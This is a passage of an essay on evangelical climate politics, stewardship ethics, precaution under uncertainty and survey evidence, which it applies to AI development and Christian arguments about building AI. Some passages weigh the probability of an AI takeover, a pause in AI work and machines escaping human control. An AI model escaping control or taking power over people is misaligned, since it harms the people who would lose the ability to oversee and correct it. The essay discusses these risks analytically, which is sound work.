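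The Washington Times (2012) complained that Wilkinson's book treats the campaign's critics as dupes of the Republican Party. Her evidence from the churches was bad news for the campaign, so any bias in its favour would make that evidence more credible.

Robin Veldman, a scholar of religion, did fieldwork in Georgia in 2011 and 2012. She told Crews (2019), in *Climate Skepticism and Evangelical Politics*, that none of the evangelicals she met brought up the Initiative. They had heard plenty from its opponents. In *The Gospel of Climate Skepticism*, Veldman argues that between 2006 and 2015 leaders of the Christian Right taught evangelicals that doubting climate change was the biblical position. These leaders questioned the science on Christian radio and television and occasionally hinted that climate campaigners were hostile to Christianity, but they seldom relied on particular verses. Evangelicals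 who also followed secular conservative media got what Veldman calls a "double dose" of skepticism.

The hints worked because many of Veldman's subjects already believed that secular forces, including environmentalists, were undermining Christianity in America, which Reading Religion describes as an "embattled mentality". Veldman had first tested a different explanation, that evangelicals ignore the climate because they expect Jesus to return soon, but she met very few people who fit it. She recalled in Arc that one man told her "we live like he's coming today, but plan like he's coming tomorrow".

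Her findings also count against using Lynn White's thesis to explain evangelical opinion. If Genesis had already made evangelicals indifferent to the climate, their leaders would not have needed years of broadcasts to make them so.

Wilkinson and Veldman seem to disagree about how much organized sceptics had influenced ordinary believers, since Wilkinson saw no sign of it in her groups. The dates may explain the difference, because Veldman says Christian Right leaders first tried to stop the Initiative behind the scenes and turned to a media campaign only around 2008. Congregations may have been uninterested in 2007 and opposed by 2011, though two small sets of interviews cannot prove it.

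### The movement since 2010

The Evangelical Environmental Network continued after the campaign ended. Its next president, Mitch Hescox, blamed the defeat on a lack of support in local churches and bargained harder with foundations over strategy. The Network also began to present pollution as a threat to life before and after birth. But it still accepts money from the Hewlett Foundation, whose *Evangelical Environmental Network* (2017) records a $150,000 grant for a "pro-life clean future agenda".

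The Initiative faded. In May 2020 its home page, *Climate Change an Evangelical Call To Action*, still described a group of "over 300 senior evangelical leaders", but below that was an advertisement for a Swedish architect's concrete house, which suggests that nobody from the campaign was maintaining the site.

In August 2022 the National Association of Evangelicals published *Loving the Least of These*, a report on climate change by the biologist Dorothy Boorse that updated one from 2011. The title comes from the same words of Jesus that the Initiative had used, and the report again makes the poor a central concern. This was a real change for an organization that had told its staff in 2006 to stay within existing policy. But it came late, and Branch notes that fewer than a quarter of white evangelicals accept that humans are changing the climate.

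The old quarrels continue. According to The Western Journal's *Christianity Today Caught Taking Funding from Major Planned Parenthood Donor*, the conservative writer Megan Basham attacked Christianity Today in September 2025 for taking Hewlett money. The Daily Wire put the total since 2022 at well over $1 million. Cizik now runs Evangelicals for Democracy. He had hoped to win the Republican Party over to climate action, but the party has moved in the opposite direction, and in January 2026 the United States left the Paris climate agreement for the second time.

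### What another campaign could copy

The meetings between scientists and church leaders are probably most worth copying. They were small, and one of them gave the movement its most effective advocate in Washington. But shared faith does not convince everyone, and it also helps opponents get a hearing. Duke heard Houghton speak at Sandy Cove and went home with a stack of his books, but he resented being told to believe Houghton because Houghton was an evangelical. He then met Calvin Beisner, another evangelical and the founder of the Interfaith Stewardship Alliance, who cast doubt on the data and suggested that climate scientists had overlooked the sun.

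Biblical language has similar limits. "Noah's ark" helped the campaigners in 1996 because it made an unfamiliar cause sound like something from Sunday school, and their opponents had no reply ready. By 2006 the opponents were also appealing to stewardship. Inhofe put the *Cornwall Declaration on Environmental Stewardship* into the Senate record as a biblical account of the steward's duties, so an undecided churchgoer could find both sides using the word.

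The campaign's greatest weakness was that its leaders had no organized followers. None of the megachurch pastors who signed the statement publicly criticized Dobson for attacking Cizik, and Dobson lost nothing by it. Peter Illyn, an evangelical pastor who had worked on the endangered species campaign, thought the Network should have started with students. He took students from Christian colleges to Washington during spring break to lobby on wildlife and mining. He said the sceptics could keep pastors out of the climate debate without winning it, because once there was a debate at all, a busy pastor would rather dig a well in Africa.

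Foundations made this weakness worse. Ball estimated that connecting local churches to a policy fight would take three to five years, but he found it much easier to raise money for advertisements about a bill. Michael Northrup, then at the Rockefeller Brothers Fund, admitted that his foundation had treated the work as "much more of a tactical play" than an effort to build an institution. The foundations pushed the Initiative into a fight before it was ready. Critics who objected to secular money were partly right, though for the wrong reason, since Hewlett did not turn the Initiative towards abortion.

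One local group did better by saying very little about climate. Georgia Interfaith Power and Light, which helps congregations save energy, offered audits to Southern Baptist churches and taught members how to cut their bills at home. At the end of the class, an organizer gave them the phone number of their electricity cooperative, which was planning three coal-fired power plants. Members of five churches called to object, and partly as a result, two of the plants were never built. This method would be hard to use against nuclear weapons or AI, because it starts with congregations cutting their own energy use, and they have no warheads or AI models to give up.

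Bean and Teles think that organized support in the churches might have held the Initiative together, and might even have persuaded Christian Right leaders to stay out of the fight. But building that support would have taken many years of local work, and climate was an especially hard issue to start with. They compare it with prison reform, where evangelicals helped change Republican policy. Thousands of evangelicals had worked in prisons and would have defended their leaders against attack. Reformers also faced weaker opposition, because no powerful group in the party depended on keeping sentences long, whereas coal and oil companies depended on defeating limits on carbon. A religious campaign that threatens a major industry is likely to face opposition from that industry's allies within the church.

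## How a steward should weigh an uncertain catastrophe

In the evangelical climate dispute, the Cornwall Alliance shared the Evangelical Climate Initiative's belief in stewardship but concluded that forcing people to cut emissions would be wrong. A believer can therefore accept the whole doctrine of stewardship and still need a rule for deciding which risks to take.

### The Cornwall Alliance's case

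The Alliance takes its name from *The Cornwall Declaration on Environmental Stewardship*, which a group of Jews, Catholics and Protestants issued in 2000. They admitted that human power over nature can do great harm, and said God calls people to "caring dominion" over the earth. But they thought many people wrongly saw humans as mainly consumers and polluters, when humans are also producers who can add to the earth's abundance. They considered bad sanitation and the smoke from wood and dung fires serious problems, but listed destructive man-made warming, overpopulation and rampant species loss among the "unfounded or undue concerns".

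The signers gave five ways to tell real problems from merely alleged ones. Real problems tend to be proven, local, of most concern to people in developing countries, clearly dangerous to life and health, and cheap to solve relative to the benefit. Alleged ones tend to be speculative, supposedly global and cataclysmic, of concern mainly to environmentalists in rich countries, very unlikely to hurt anyone, and expensive to address.

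The Cornwall Alliance (2009) applied this thinking to climate in *An Evangelical Declaration on Global Warming*. Its signers affirmed that God made the earth's ecosystems "robust, resilient, self-regulating, and self-correcting", and denied that small changes in the chemistry of the air could dangerously alter the climate. They said societies escaping poverty need abundant, affordable energy, which for now has to come largely from fossil and nuclear fuels. Since the poor spend a larger share of their income on energy, they compared mandatory emission cuts to a regressive tax and said these broke the biblical requirement to protect the poor.

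The concern for the poor deserves a serious answer. The Alliance's longer report, *A Renewed Call to Truth, Prudence, and Protection of the Poor*, estimated that two billion people cooked and heated with wood and dung, and that the smoke killed millions of them every year. Families breathing that smoke need electricity now, and a steward who makes it more expensive is responsible for the consequences.

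### Theology, economics and science

According to Baptist News Global, Calvin Beisner, the Alliance's founder, said that global-warming alarmism failed the tests of "science, economics, and theology". Someone could accept one of these three claims and reject the others.

The theological claim is that a wise God would not make a fragile world. The report's theology chapter, to which Beisner and Phillips contributed, argues that God could hardly have called the earth "very good" if a rise in carbon dioxide from 0.027% to 0.039% of the atmosphere could ruin it, and that a skilful engineer would have built in feedbacks to keep the climate stable. The chapter also cites God's promises after the Flood that the seasons will continue and that water will never again cover the earth. Wayne Grudem, an adviser to the group, had argued in 2006 that God was unlikely to have designed a world that people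 would destroy by cooking, keeping warm and travelling.

The chapter describes the earth as durable but "not immune to harm". A critic writing as dana1981 (2014), in *Global warming*, therefore went too far in taking the Alliance to believe that the climate can correct any damage humans do. But the earth's ability to recover may not protect the people living on it. The chapter's own examples of recovery are the ice ages and Noah's Flood, and the Flood killed everyone outside the ark. On Bauckham's reading, God's promise after the Flood does not stop humans from destroying the earth themselves.

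The scientific claim has changed. In his Senate testimony, *Annotated Oral Testimony of Dr. E. Calvin Beisner*, Beisner (2006) called human emissions a minor cause of warming but cited as credible an estimate that doubling carbon dioxide would warm the earth by about 3°C. Three years later, the Alliance's report put the figure at 0.5°C (0.9°F). The report compared the earth's actual average surface temperature, 59°F, with the average of about 140°F it gave for a greenhouse effect without feedbacks. It concluded that feedbacks remove 58% of greenhouse warming, and took 58% off the 2.16°F that doubling carbon dioxide would cause without them. But the 140°F figure describes an imaginary atmosphere in which warm air does not rise. Rising air explains most of the gap between 140°F and 59°F, and the 2.16°F figure already accounts for it, so the report subtracts the same cooling twice.

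In December 2009 Beisner told Baptist Press that natural causes were overwhelmingly responsible for recent climate change. In an interview for The Stand's *This Is My Father's World* (2025), he rejected the view that "it's all a hoax" and called man-made warming real but unlikely to become catastrophic. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change contradicts most of this. In its 2021 assessment, the Panel found that humans had caused essentially all the warming since the late nineteenth century, and its best estimate for a doubling of carbon dioxide was 3°C of warming. Beisner also told The Stand that the Panel had admitted in 2001 that predicting future temperatures was impossible. In the passage he seems to mean, the Panel goes on to say that scientists can estimate the probabilities of different future climates, which people need in order to weigh the risk.

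The economic claim is that cutting emissions costs more than it is worth, and that adapting to a warmer world is a better use of the money. Senators disputed the costs at the 2007 hearing of the Senate Committee on Environment and Public Works where Ball testified. Inhofe cited an estimate that one climate bill would cost each family $4,500 a year. Boxer had already said that Britain had cut its emissions by about 19% since 1990 while its economy grew by 45%, though Britain's experience does not show that Kenya could do the same. Beisner also argues that growth itself protects nature. Scientific American's *Pope Francis Backs Science, Warns of Climate Risk* quotes his reply to the pope's 2015 encyclical on the environment, that wealth lets people afford better stewardship. This is often true of soot and dirty water, which a richer country can clean up later, but it is a poor guide to harm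 that nobody can undo.

It is hard to tell which claim matters most to the Alliance's position. According to MasterResource, a blog sympathetic to the Alliance, only the first of the group's ten reasons for opposing climate policy in 2014 rested even partly on faith. In *'Cornwallism' and Arguments against Greenhouse Gas Emissions Reductions* (2020), Björnberg, Röcklinsberg and Sandin classed the group as climate change deniers but found that its case often relied on premises that made the science irrelevant, which they call "relevance denialism". Beisner's record gives them some support, since his account of the science shifted in both directions while his policy stayed the same. But someone concerned enough about the cost of energy could also keep the same policy through those changes.

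The Alliance's theology chapter concedes that stewardship is "necessary, but not sufficient" because it does not tell people how to choose between competing goods, so the chapter turns to cost-benefit analysis. On that approach, people should reduce pollution until removing one more unit costs as much as it is worth. Even an evangelical critic, in *Things We Can Affirm in Cornwall Alliance's Declaration* (2009), thought most evangelicals could accept a number of the chapter's statements. Clough (2010), in *Training Your People How to Think About Climate Change*, recommended the report to pastors but granted that unprecedented policies could be justified if humans were warming the planet and the result would be a global catastrophe. He disagreed with the campaigners about the facts and about which side had the burden of proof.

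### Precaution and Pascal's wager

In their 2001 statement *Global Climate Change*, the Catholic bishops of the United States accepted the scientific consensus without claiming expertise of their own. Although some uncertainty remained, they thought it prudent to "take steps now to mitigate possible negative effects in the future". Pope Francis later invoked the precautionary principle by name, as Carbon Brief's *Papal encyclical* shows.

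A steward has a particular reason to prefer this rule. He manages someone else's property. If he is too careful, he can usually change course later, but he cannot restore an estate he has ruined.

The objection to precaution is that restraint can also do grave harm. Beisner asked the senators to imagine that Congress had made the drug DES compulsory. Doctors in the 1950s thought it would prevent miscarriages, but it did not, and it raised the risk of cancer in women exposed to it before birth. The example shows that a well-meant remedy can be worse than the problem, though it also supports precaution, since a more cautious medical profession would have tested DES for longer before prescribing it. The American bishops also warned that misguided responses to climate change could burden the poor as much as inaction. A precautionary rule therefore needs a way to compare dangers when every option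 has one. The best candidate is reversibility. People who die because electricity came too late cannot be brought back, but the survivors can still change the policy, whereas nobody could correct a mistake that ended humanity.

In *Environmental Wager*, Andy Crouch (2005) offered moderate evangelicals a simpler argument by applying Pascal's wager to climate change. The philosopher Blaise Pascal had argued that someone who believes in God loses nothing if God does not exist, while someone who wrongly disbelieves loses everything. Crouch argued that if people act and the worst predictions prove false, they will have lost little and gained better technology and more secure energy. If they do nothing and the predictions prove true, they will leave their descendants "a blighted world".

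Jordan Ballor replied for the Acton Institute that Pascal's argument works only when the stakes are eternal, and that Crouch had ignored what else the money could do. In 2004 a panel of economists had ranked climate change last or nearly last among ten global problems, well below HIV/AIDS and malnutrition. Ballor quoted two of the panelists: Vernon Smith, who argued that spending too early on future damage would leave our descendants with less to spend on it themselves, and Thomas Schelling, who thought they would be much richer than we are. In Acton's *Pascal and Climate Change*, Ballor also noted that the columnist Gerard Baker, who had used a similar wager, admitted that believing in man-made warming and being wrong could be expensive.

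Ballor is right that Crouch's argument depends mostly on the claim that we have "little to lose" by acting. If acting costs little, the cost-benefit rule already justifies it without Pascal's wager. If it costs a great deal, the wager leaves out that cost, which is half the calculation. But precaution can be justified without eternal stakes, as it is when people insure their houses against fire. Smith's and Schelling's arguments also assume that our descendants will exist and be well off, which an existential catastrophe would prevent.

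### A project with a 1% chance of ruin

Suppose a project yields 100 units of benefit if it goes well, but has a 1% chance of ending in irreversible ruin. Its expected benefit is 0.99 × 100, or 99 units. If ruin does R units of harm, the expected loss is 0.01 × R. Under the cost-benefit rule, the project is therefore acceptable as long as R is less than 9,900. If success were worth 1,000 units, the limit would rise to 99,000. Under a strict precautionary rule, the project would be unacceptable however large the benefit, because ruin is possible.

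The calculation assigns ruin a finite value. A steward can object that he has no right to set that value, because the estate is not his to sell. But if he treats the loss as infinite, a one-in-a-billion chance of ruin outweighs any benefit, and since even staying at home may carry some tiny chance of ruin, every choice looks equally terrible. He could instead choose the option with the lowest chance of ruin and consider benefits only to break ties, but then he would give up a cure for malaria to remove a one-in-a-billion risk. In practice he needs a probability below which he ignores the danger, and Genesis does not provide one.

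Economists have faced the same problem. The Alliance's report takes its 2.16°F figure from a 2009 article by Martin Weitzman, whose main argument is awkward for the Alliance. Weitzman showed that if the probability of climate disasters falls too slowly as they become worse, the expected loss can be unlimited. The result of a cost-benefit calculation then depends largely on which extreme cases the economist leaves out.

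Small risks also accumulate when they are repeated. If ruin means a loss of 5,000 units, each project has an expected net gain of 49 units and passes the test. But a steward who accepts 69 such projects, each with an independent 1% risk of ruin, is more likely than not to ruin the estate. Anyone using the cost-benefit rule must therefore count the later gains that ruin would prevent as part of the loss.

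Now suppose that waiting a year loses 10 units, because people die whom the project would have saved, but the year's safety work halves the chance of ruin to 0.5%. If R is the loss from ruin, going ahead at once is worth 99 − 0.01R and waiting is worth 99.5 − 10 − 0.005R. Waiting is better if R is more than 1,900 units. If R is 5,000, the project is worth doing today, but doing it next year is better. A cost-benefit rule can therefore favor a pause, for a reason close to Riedener's demand for due care. But if nobody uses the year to make the project safer, the 10 units are lost without any reduction in risk.

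Finally, people may dispute the 1%. The highest cost of ruin at which the project still breaks even changes quickly with the probability:

| Chance of ruin | Project is worth doing if ruin costs less than |
| --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 99,900 units |
| 1% | 9,900 units |
| 10% | 900 units |

If a steward trusts two experts equally, and one puts the risk at 0.1% and the other at 10%, he should use the average, 5.05%. The limit is then about 1,880 units, much nearer the pessimist's figure than the optimist's. Disagreement among experts is therefore a bad reason to act as if the optimists were right. The steward still has to judge how much trust each expert deserves, so the highest estimate should not automatically decide the matter.

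### Cures in place of cheap energy

Restraining AI would mainly postpone the promised benefits of new medicines and relief from poverty. Most of the Cornwall Declaration's tests would class an AI takeover as a merely alleged problem, because it is speculative, global and cataclysmic, and nobody has firmly established the risk. But any danger of human extinction would fail those tests, as full nuclear war would have in 1983, because nobody can prove by experience that something ends humanity. The tests are useful for deciding whether to spend money on clean water or on a doubtful scare, but a steward who relied on them alone would never prepare for an unprecedented disaster.

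If going ahead carried a 10% risk of takeover, Christiano's figure for the next year, AI would be worth building only if a takeover were less than nine times as bad as success is good. At 50%, his figure for the next three years, a takeover would have to be no worse than success is good. Few people who think of the earth as a trust would accept either risk. But they might accept a much smaller one, and refusing all risk would mean refusing the cures permanently.

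We can estimate how many deaths a delay in advanced AI might allow. About 60 million of the world's roughly 8 billion people die each year. Even if advanced AI could prevent all those deaths from the day it arrived, a year's pause would lose the lives of about 0.75% of the people now alive. Counting only them, the pause would still save more lives than it lost if it reduced the chance of everyone dying by more than 0.75 percentage points. The reduction needed would be larger if a takeover left many people alive, and smaller if we counted future generations. The main uncertainty is whether a pause would reduce the risk at all. It might if developers used the time to secure their systems, as Christiano proposes, but it might not if one company stopped and its rivals carried on.

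The probability is disputed, but a believer can take Christiano's estimate seriously without being convinced by it. Someone who gives his estimate for the coming year a one-in-ten chance of being right, and otherwise sees no danger, is back at a 1% risk of catastrophe.

### Where the comparison with climate fails

Climate scientists still disagree about how much warming a given amount of carbon dioxide will cause, but their estimates fall within a fairly narrow range, while estimates of the danger from AI range from near zero to about 50%. Climate scientists can also check their models against thermometer readings going back to the nineteenth century and ice cores that go back much further. AI researchers have incidents such as the Hugging Face break-in, but they cannot infer from these how often such behaviour would lead to a takeover. A steward should therefore be more willing to revise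 a figure such as 10% for AI than a figure for global temperature.

The benefits of AI are also less certain than those of coal power. The Alliance could contrast the known value of electricity with the speculative value of a cooler planet, because coal-fired power stations already work. Many of the cures that AI might bring do not yet exist, so people who oppose a pause are also asking others to act on a forecast.

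The Alliance's preference for adaptation is even harder to transfer to AI. Its report argues that people can cope with rising seas because the water will rise slowly enough for them to rebuild. Nobody could rebuild after extinction, and people who had permanently lost control to machines could adapt only as far as the machines allowed. The argument from a wise designer doesn't offer much reassurance either, because Christians who believe that God built stabilizing feedbacks into the climate have no similar reason to think that OpenAI built them into its agents.

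## Whether stewardship beliefs and messages change attitudes

Believers can accept that God holds them responsible for the earth without changing their minds about any particular danger. Lynn White's thesis was about whole societies over many centuries, but social scientists drew from it a prediction about individuals that surveys could test. If Christianity teaches people to master nature, Christians should care less about the environment than other people do.

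### Early tests of White's thesis

Hand and Van Liere (1984) wrote in *Religion, Mastery-Over-Nature, and Environmental Concern* that few people had tested this widely discussed idea. Peterson and Liu (2008) list Hand and Van Liere's study among several that found that people outside organized religion had more environmentally oriented worldviews than biblical literalists. *Religion and Attitudes toward the Environment* (Greeley, 1993) checked an earlier study of 300 adults in Tulsa, Oklahoma, against a national survey. It confirmed that biblical literalists were less willing to spend money on the environment, as were Christians in general and people confident that God exists.

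These correlations fit White's thesis, but they don't show that Genesis is the cause. Literalists also tend to be politically conservative, and conservatives may oppose environmental spending because they oppose most government spending.

Other researchers found that religion made no difference to environmental concern, or even increased it. Sherkat and Ellison (2007) tried to reconcile these results using the 1993 General Social Survey, a national survey of American adults. They found that religious affiliation, participation and beliefs influenced environmental concern and activism in several ways, some of which worked against others. Similarly, Stanford and Brewer (2011), in *Dominion or Stewardship*, found that religiosity influenced environmentalism through both conservative ideology and political activism. These two effects roughly cancelled out, so a researcher who looked only at religiosity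 would have found almost no overall effect.

### Why so many evangelicals accept the duty but not the alarm

*How Religion Intersects With Americans’ Views on the Environment* (Alper, 2022) reports a survey in which Pew asked 10,156 American adults whether God gave humans a duty to protect and care for the earth, and how serious a problem climate change is.

| Group | Accept a God-given duty to protect the earth | Consider climate change extremely or very serious |
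| --- | --- | --- |
| Evangelical Protestants | 86% | 34% |
| Historically Black Protestants | 86% | 68% |
| All people with a religion | 80% | 52% |
| People with no religion | 34% | 70% |

Evangelicals and members of historically Black churches accept the duty of stewardship at the same rate, and three-quarters of each group say the Bible contains lessons about the environment. Yet members of historically Black churches are twice as likely to be alarmed about the climate, a difference that belief in stewardship cannot explain.

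Concern about climate change differs much more by party than by religion. Only 17% of Republican evangelicals considered climate change extremely or very serious, compared with 78% of Democratic evangelicals. Pew also estimated the effects of traits including party, religion, age, education, race and income, each with the others held constant. In those estimates, Republicans were 54 percentage points less likely than Democrats to be this concerned, while evangelicals were only 5 points less likely than people with no religion.

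That calculation may understate the influence of religion. If growing up in an evangelical church makes someone more likely to become a Republican, a comparison within each party leaves out part of the church's influence. But people may also choose churches that suit their politics, and a single survey cannot separate that choice from the church's influence. There is also some evidence that religion has an influence apart from party. The Psychologist described research in which belief in climate change predicted support for environmental policies less strongly among more religious people, even after the researchers accounted for political orientation.

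Among Christians, belief in stewardship goes with greater support for environmental policy. In the second of three studies in *Religion, environmental guilt, and pro-environmental support* (2021), Christians whose belief in stewardship was one standard deviation stronger supported such policies by about 0.17 standard deviations more. An equal step towards identifying as a strong Republican went with about 0.41 standard deviations less support, a difference more than twice as large. Among Americans as a whole, belief in stewardship is about equally common whether or not people are very concerned about the climate. Alper reports that 65% of those who were very concerned accepted the God-given duty, as did 67% of those who were less concerned. But the very concerned group includes many atheists, who tend to worry about the climate and cannot believe in a duty from God.

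Pew also asked whether God gave humans the right to use the earth for their own benefit. Three-quarters of those who saw little or no problem with the climate agreed, compared with 45% of the very concerned. Pew calls this view "dominionism", though it is not the political programme of that name. It also differs somewhat from the mastery reading, since 72% of evangelicals accept both the right and the duty. Pew Research Center's *Religion and views on the environment* (2025), based on a survey from 2023-24, reports that only 3% of Americans accepted the right without the duty, so hardly anyone openly holds the view that White blamed for the ecological crisis. In the same survey, 91% of evangelicals accepted the duty, but only 28% thought humans were the main cause of global warming.

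Evangelicals who are not worried give reasons that are compatible with stewardship. In the 2022 survey, 34% of all evangelicals said climate change was not a serious problem because the world has much bigger ones, and 29% because God is in control of the climate. Only 15% said it was not happening. Two-thirds thought stricter environmental laws cost too many jobs and hurt the economy. Someone with these views can sincerely believe that God will hold him to account for the earth and still see no need to act on climate change.

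Beliefs about the end of the world are modestly linked to concern about climate change. Among people who think that we are living in the end times and that the world will get worse until Jesus returns, 40% considered climate change extremely or very serious, compared with 62% of those who do not believe we are in the end times. The gap is larger than Veldman's interviews in Georgia would suggest, but the figures do not adjust for political party.

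Seven in ten Americans who attend services at least monthly told Pew that sermons said little or nothing about climate change. Of those who heard at least some discussion, 68% were very concerned about it, compared with 38% of those who heard little or none. Alper cautions that people may pick churches where others share their views, or remember the sermons that interest them. The Daily Climate's *Has there been a “greening” of Christianity?* finds that American Christians have, if anything, become less concerned about the environment over two decades, whatever national leaders have taught.

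### Experiments with religious messages

In *Green as the gospel*, Shin and Preston (2021) randomly assigned 588 people to read one of three articles. One used Bible passages to support stewardship, another used them to support dominion, and the third was on an unrelated topic. Religious participants who read the stewardship article expressed more concern about climate change than those who read either of the others. The dominion article did not produce a corresponding drop in concern, according to the University of Illinois News Bureau.

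In another experiment, Shin and Preston had 498 people read about Pope Francis's encyclical on the environment, his position on birth control, or something unrelated. Reading about the encyclical increased belief in climate change and the sense that climate change is a moral issue, but the effect depended on how favourably readers viewed the pope. A Catholic message may therefore have little effect on a Protestant who distrusts the pope.

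Shin and Preston questioned people right after they had read the articles, so the experiments cannot show whether the concern lasted. They also cannot show which reading of Genesis is right. The researchers wrote mock articles for both sides using real Bible passages, and the meaning of the Hebrew verbs does not depend on which article was more persuasive.

Two further experiments examined the emotions involved. Ng and Eom (2023), in *Religious Stewardship and Pro-Environmental Action*, showed some of their 604 American Christians a video about the human responsibility to care for God's creation, and showed others a more general religious message or a control. The stewardship video made people feel guiltier and angrier about environmental problems, and people who felt this way were more likely to sign a petition for environmental policies. The general religious message had no significant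 effect on policy support, which suggests that mentioning God is not enough to increase it.

This evidence is weaker than it may sound because Ng and Eom randomly assigned the videos, but not the guilt or the anger. People who feel guilty about pollution may be readier to sign for other reasons. Each group also had only about 200 people. If half would have signed anyway, a comparison of that size can reliably detect a rise of about 14 percentage points, but will often miss a smaller one.

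The last study in *Religion, environmental guilt, and pro-environmental support* allows a rough estimate of how much a short message raises support for environmental policies. Christians who received a reminder of stewardship scored 0.29 points higher on a scale of stewardship belief than those who didn't. Each extra point of belief went with about 0.10 points more support for the policies, counting both the direct link and the one through guilt. Multiplying the two gives a tiny increase of about 0.03 points, and even that assumes the belief causes the support. To the researchers' surprise, a message about a God who controls events raised stewardship belief by just as much, which suggests that Christians may not see the two ideas as opposites.

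In other experiments, religious messages had no effect on support for conservation or reduced it. For *The Influence of Religion and Messages from Religious Authorities*, Clements (2013) asked 608 people, recruited through a website that pays for small online tasks, about a proposed limit on water use. A Christian message about saving water reduced support for the limit, including among the 206 Christians. In another experiment, where participants could give real money to protect endangered species, a religious message did not change how many people gave or how much they gave.

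Pew ran a larger test in September 2022 with more than 3,000 adults. A third of them first read that many religious leaders, including Pope Francis and leaders of the National Association of Evangelicals, say humanity has a moral and religious obligation to do less harm to the environment. Reading the statement made almost no difference overall. Of those who read it, 67% said humans were doing a great deal or quite a bit of harm, compared with 68% of those who read no statement. Among Catholics the figure rose from 64% to 76%. Among white evangelicals it fell from 51% to 41%, but the sample included so few of them that the drop could be due to chance. The statement did not significantly change how much anyone thought people should sacrifice for future generations.

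These results are probably mixed because most Christians already accept stewardship. A message that repeats it can do little to change their minds, and it doesn't reduce their doubts about the danger or the remedy. The messenger seems to matter too, since Catholics and white evangelicals responded so differently to the same sentence. *Green and Good?* (2024), an experiment with 715 American adults, found similar limits to moral language in general. Climate messages that matched people's moral outlook were no more effective, but people rated mismatched ones as less effective.

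Messages on other religious subjects may be more able to change attitudes. Springer Nature Communities' *Telling Americans God is In Control of Earth's Future Saps Their Concern* describes an experiment with over 3,300 adults, in which reading that religious scholars agree God controls the earth's future made people less concerned about climate change. This gives some support to Kaufman's fear that trust in providence makes people careless, though the experiment didn't test whether God is in control. Christians may also misjudge their own leaders' views. According to ScienceBlog's *90 percent of U.S. Christian leaders believe climate change is real*, they guessed that about half of those leaders deny that humans affect the climate, when only about a tenth do. Telling them the true figure partly corrected this misperception.

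### Evidence on AI

Surveys about religion and AI have mostly concerned the church's own use of the technology. Lifeway Research surveyed 1,200 American Protestants who attend services at least monthly for *Protestant Churchgoer Views On Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Christianity Daily's *3 in 5 churchgoers concerned about AI’s impact on Christianity* reports that 61% were concerned about AI's influence on Christianity, including 67% of those with evangelical beliefs and 55% of the others. Respondents were almost evenly divided over whether pastors should use AI to help prepare sermons. People can dislike AI-written sermons without fearing an AI takeover, so these answers provide little evidence about concern over catastrophe. A survey of churchgoers alone also can't show whether they worry more than people who don't attend church.

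*Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reports that 77% of registered voters in a Fox News poll considered it extremely or very urgent for the government to address AI regulation. That share is too large to come from one party alone, so the issue did not divide Americans in May 2026 as sharply as climate change had in 2022, when 83% of Democrats and 25% of Republicans were very concerned about it. A religious message about AI might therefore meet less partisan resistance than one about climate change, at least until the parties take opposing sides.

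There is little sign that religious Americans are more willing than secular ones to make sacrifices for people not yet born, though Wygnanski's argument might suggest they would be. In Pew's 2022 survey, 52% of evangelicals said they would change the way they live if they knew it would help future generations, compared with 60% of people with no religion. The most religiously committed Americans were about as willing as the least committed. People may not act as they say they would, and Wygnanski could reply that few churches teach Ratzinger's theology of history. But secular Americans do not seem to lack the motive he thinks they need religion to provide.

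No one appears to have published an experiment on whether a stewardship message changes believers' views of AI or human extinction. A good experiment would give every group except a control the same short account of how AI might escape human control. The first group would read only this account. The second would also read that God has entrusted the earth to humans, and the third would read all of this plus a statement that the trust includes humanity's own survival. Comparing the second and third groups would show whether the disputed second step of the argument persuades anyone. A fourth group could read the account and a statement that God commands humans to develop the world, to test whether the dominion mandate makes people less willing to restrain AI.

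The researchers would need to record each person's party, religion and opinion of the messenger, and publish their analysis plan in advance. They should ask about a specific policy, such as a one-year pause, and give people a chance to write to a senator or donate part of their payment, because people can agree with a statement without giving up any time or money. They should also ask again a month later. The sample would have to be large, since messages about climate change seldom move opinion by more than a few percentage points. If half of the participants would support a pause anyway, an 80% chance of detecting a 4-point rise requires about 2,400 people in each of the five groups, or 12,000 in total.

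## Dominion as a reason to build AI and a reason to restrain it

Some Christians conclude that God wants humans to build AI because it helps them carry out his command to fill and subdue the earth. Others stress that God gave this command to humans, who therefore may not hand over their rule to machines.

### The case for building

Nobody could subdue the earth with bare hands, so the dominion mandate seems to include making tools. Joshua Fullman, who teaches humanities at Pepperdine University, traces toolmaking back to the time before Adam and Eve sinned in *Toward a Language of Creation*, published in Christian Scholar's Review. Genesis mentions gold and resin in a land watered by a river from Eden, and Fullman imagines the couple using them for tools and art, just as they would have grafted trees and discovered new fruits. If he is right, technology was part of God's original plan, not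 only a way of coping with a damaged world. But this is conjecture, and the first metalworker Genesis mentions is a descendant of Cain, born after Adam and Eve sinned.

AI can then count as the newest tool. Gaudet and Ogden, in *Thinking Biblically About Artificial Intelligence*, call it at its best "a by-product of the creation mandate", a way of taking dominion over data for a neighbour's good. In *AI and the Creation Mandate*, the biblical scholar Michael Bird gives the example of AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system that maps the three-dimensional structures of proteins, which helps researchers understand diseases and design drugs. Bird says such systems help humanity "subdue" the microbial world. He also thinks AI can serve creation care, and mentions sensors that track endangered species by sound. In WORLD's *A reflexive fear of AI doesn't serve Christ*, Isaac Willour, who lobbies companies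 on behalf of conservative investors, adds two more uses, Bible translation and the fight against human trafficking.

The Christian Transhumanist Association takes the argument furthest. Transhumanists want to use technology to overcome human limits such as ageing and death, and many are not religious. In *The Creation Mandate*, the association cites Psalm 8 and the Letter to the Hebrews, which teach that God put everything under human rule. The group takes "everything" to include microbes, molecules and DNA, and concludes that "disease and death are failures of rule". On this view, a child's death from malaria shows that humans have not finished the work God gave them, and anyone who delays a cure is neglecting that work. The group's precedent is Noah's ark, a huge piece of technology that God ordered Noah to build in order to preserve life.

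Hebrews only partly supports this programme. Right after the words the Association quotes, the writer admits that we do not yet see everything under human rule, then turns to Jesus, who defeats death by dying. Christians have usually expected the resurrection, rather than better medicine, to end death. But someone who rejects the hope of abolishing death through medicine can still accept that God wants humans to cure malaria.

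In *Logos-Like Machines*, Philip Primeau (2026) bases his argument more on the image of God than on the command to exercise dominion. He thinks creatures made in the likeness of a Creator will naturally create, and that the human intellect is among the noblest things they could try to imitate. He concludes that Christians should have expected AI and should welcome it "in theory, at least".

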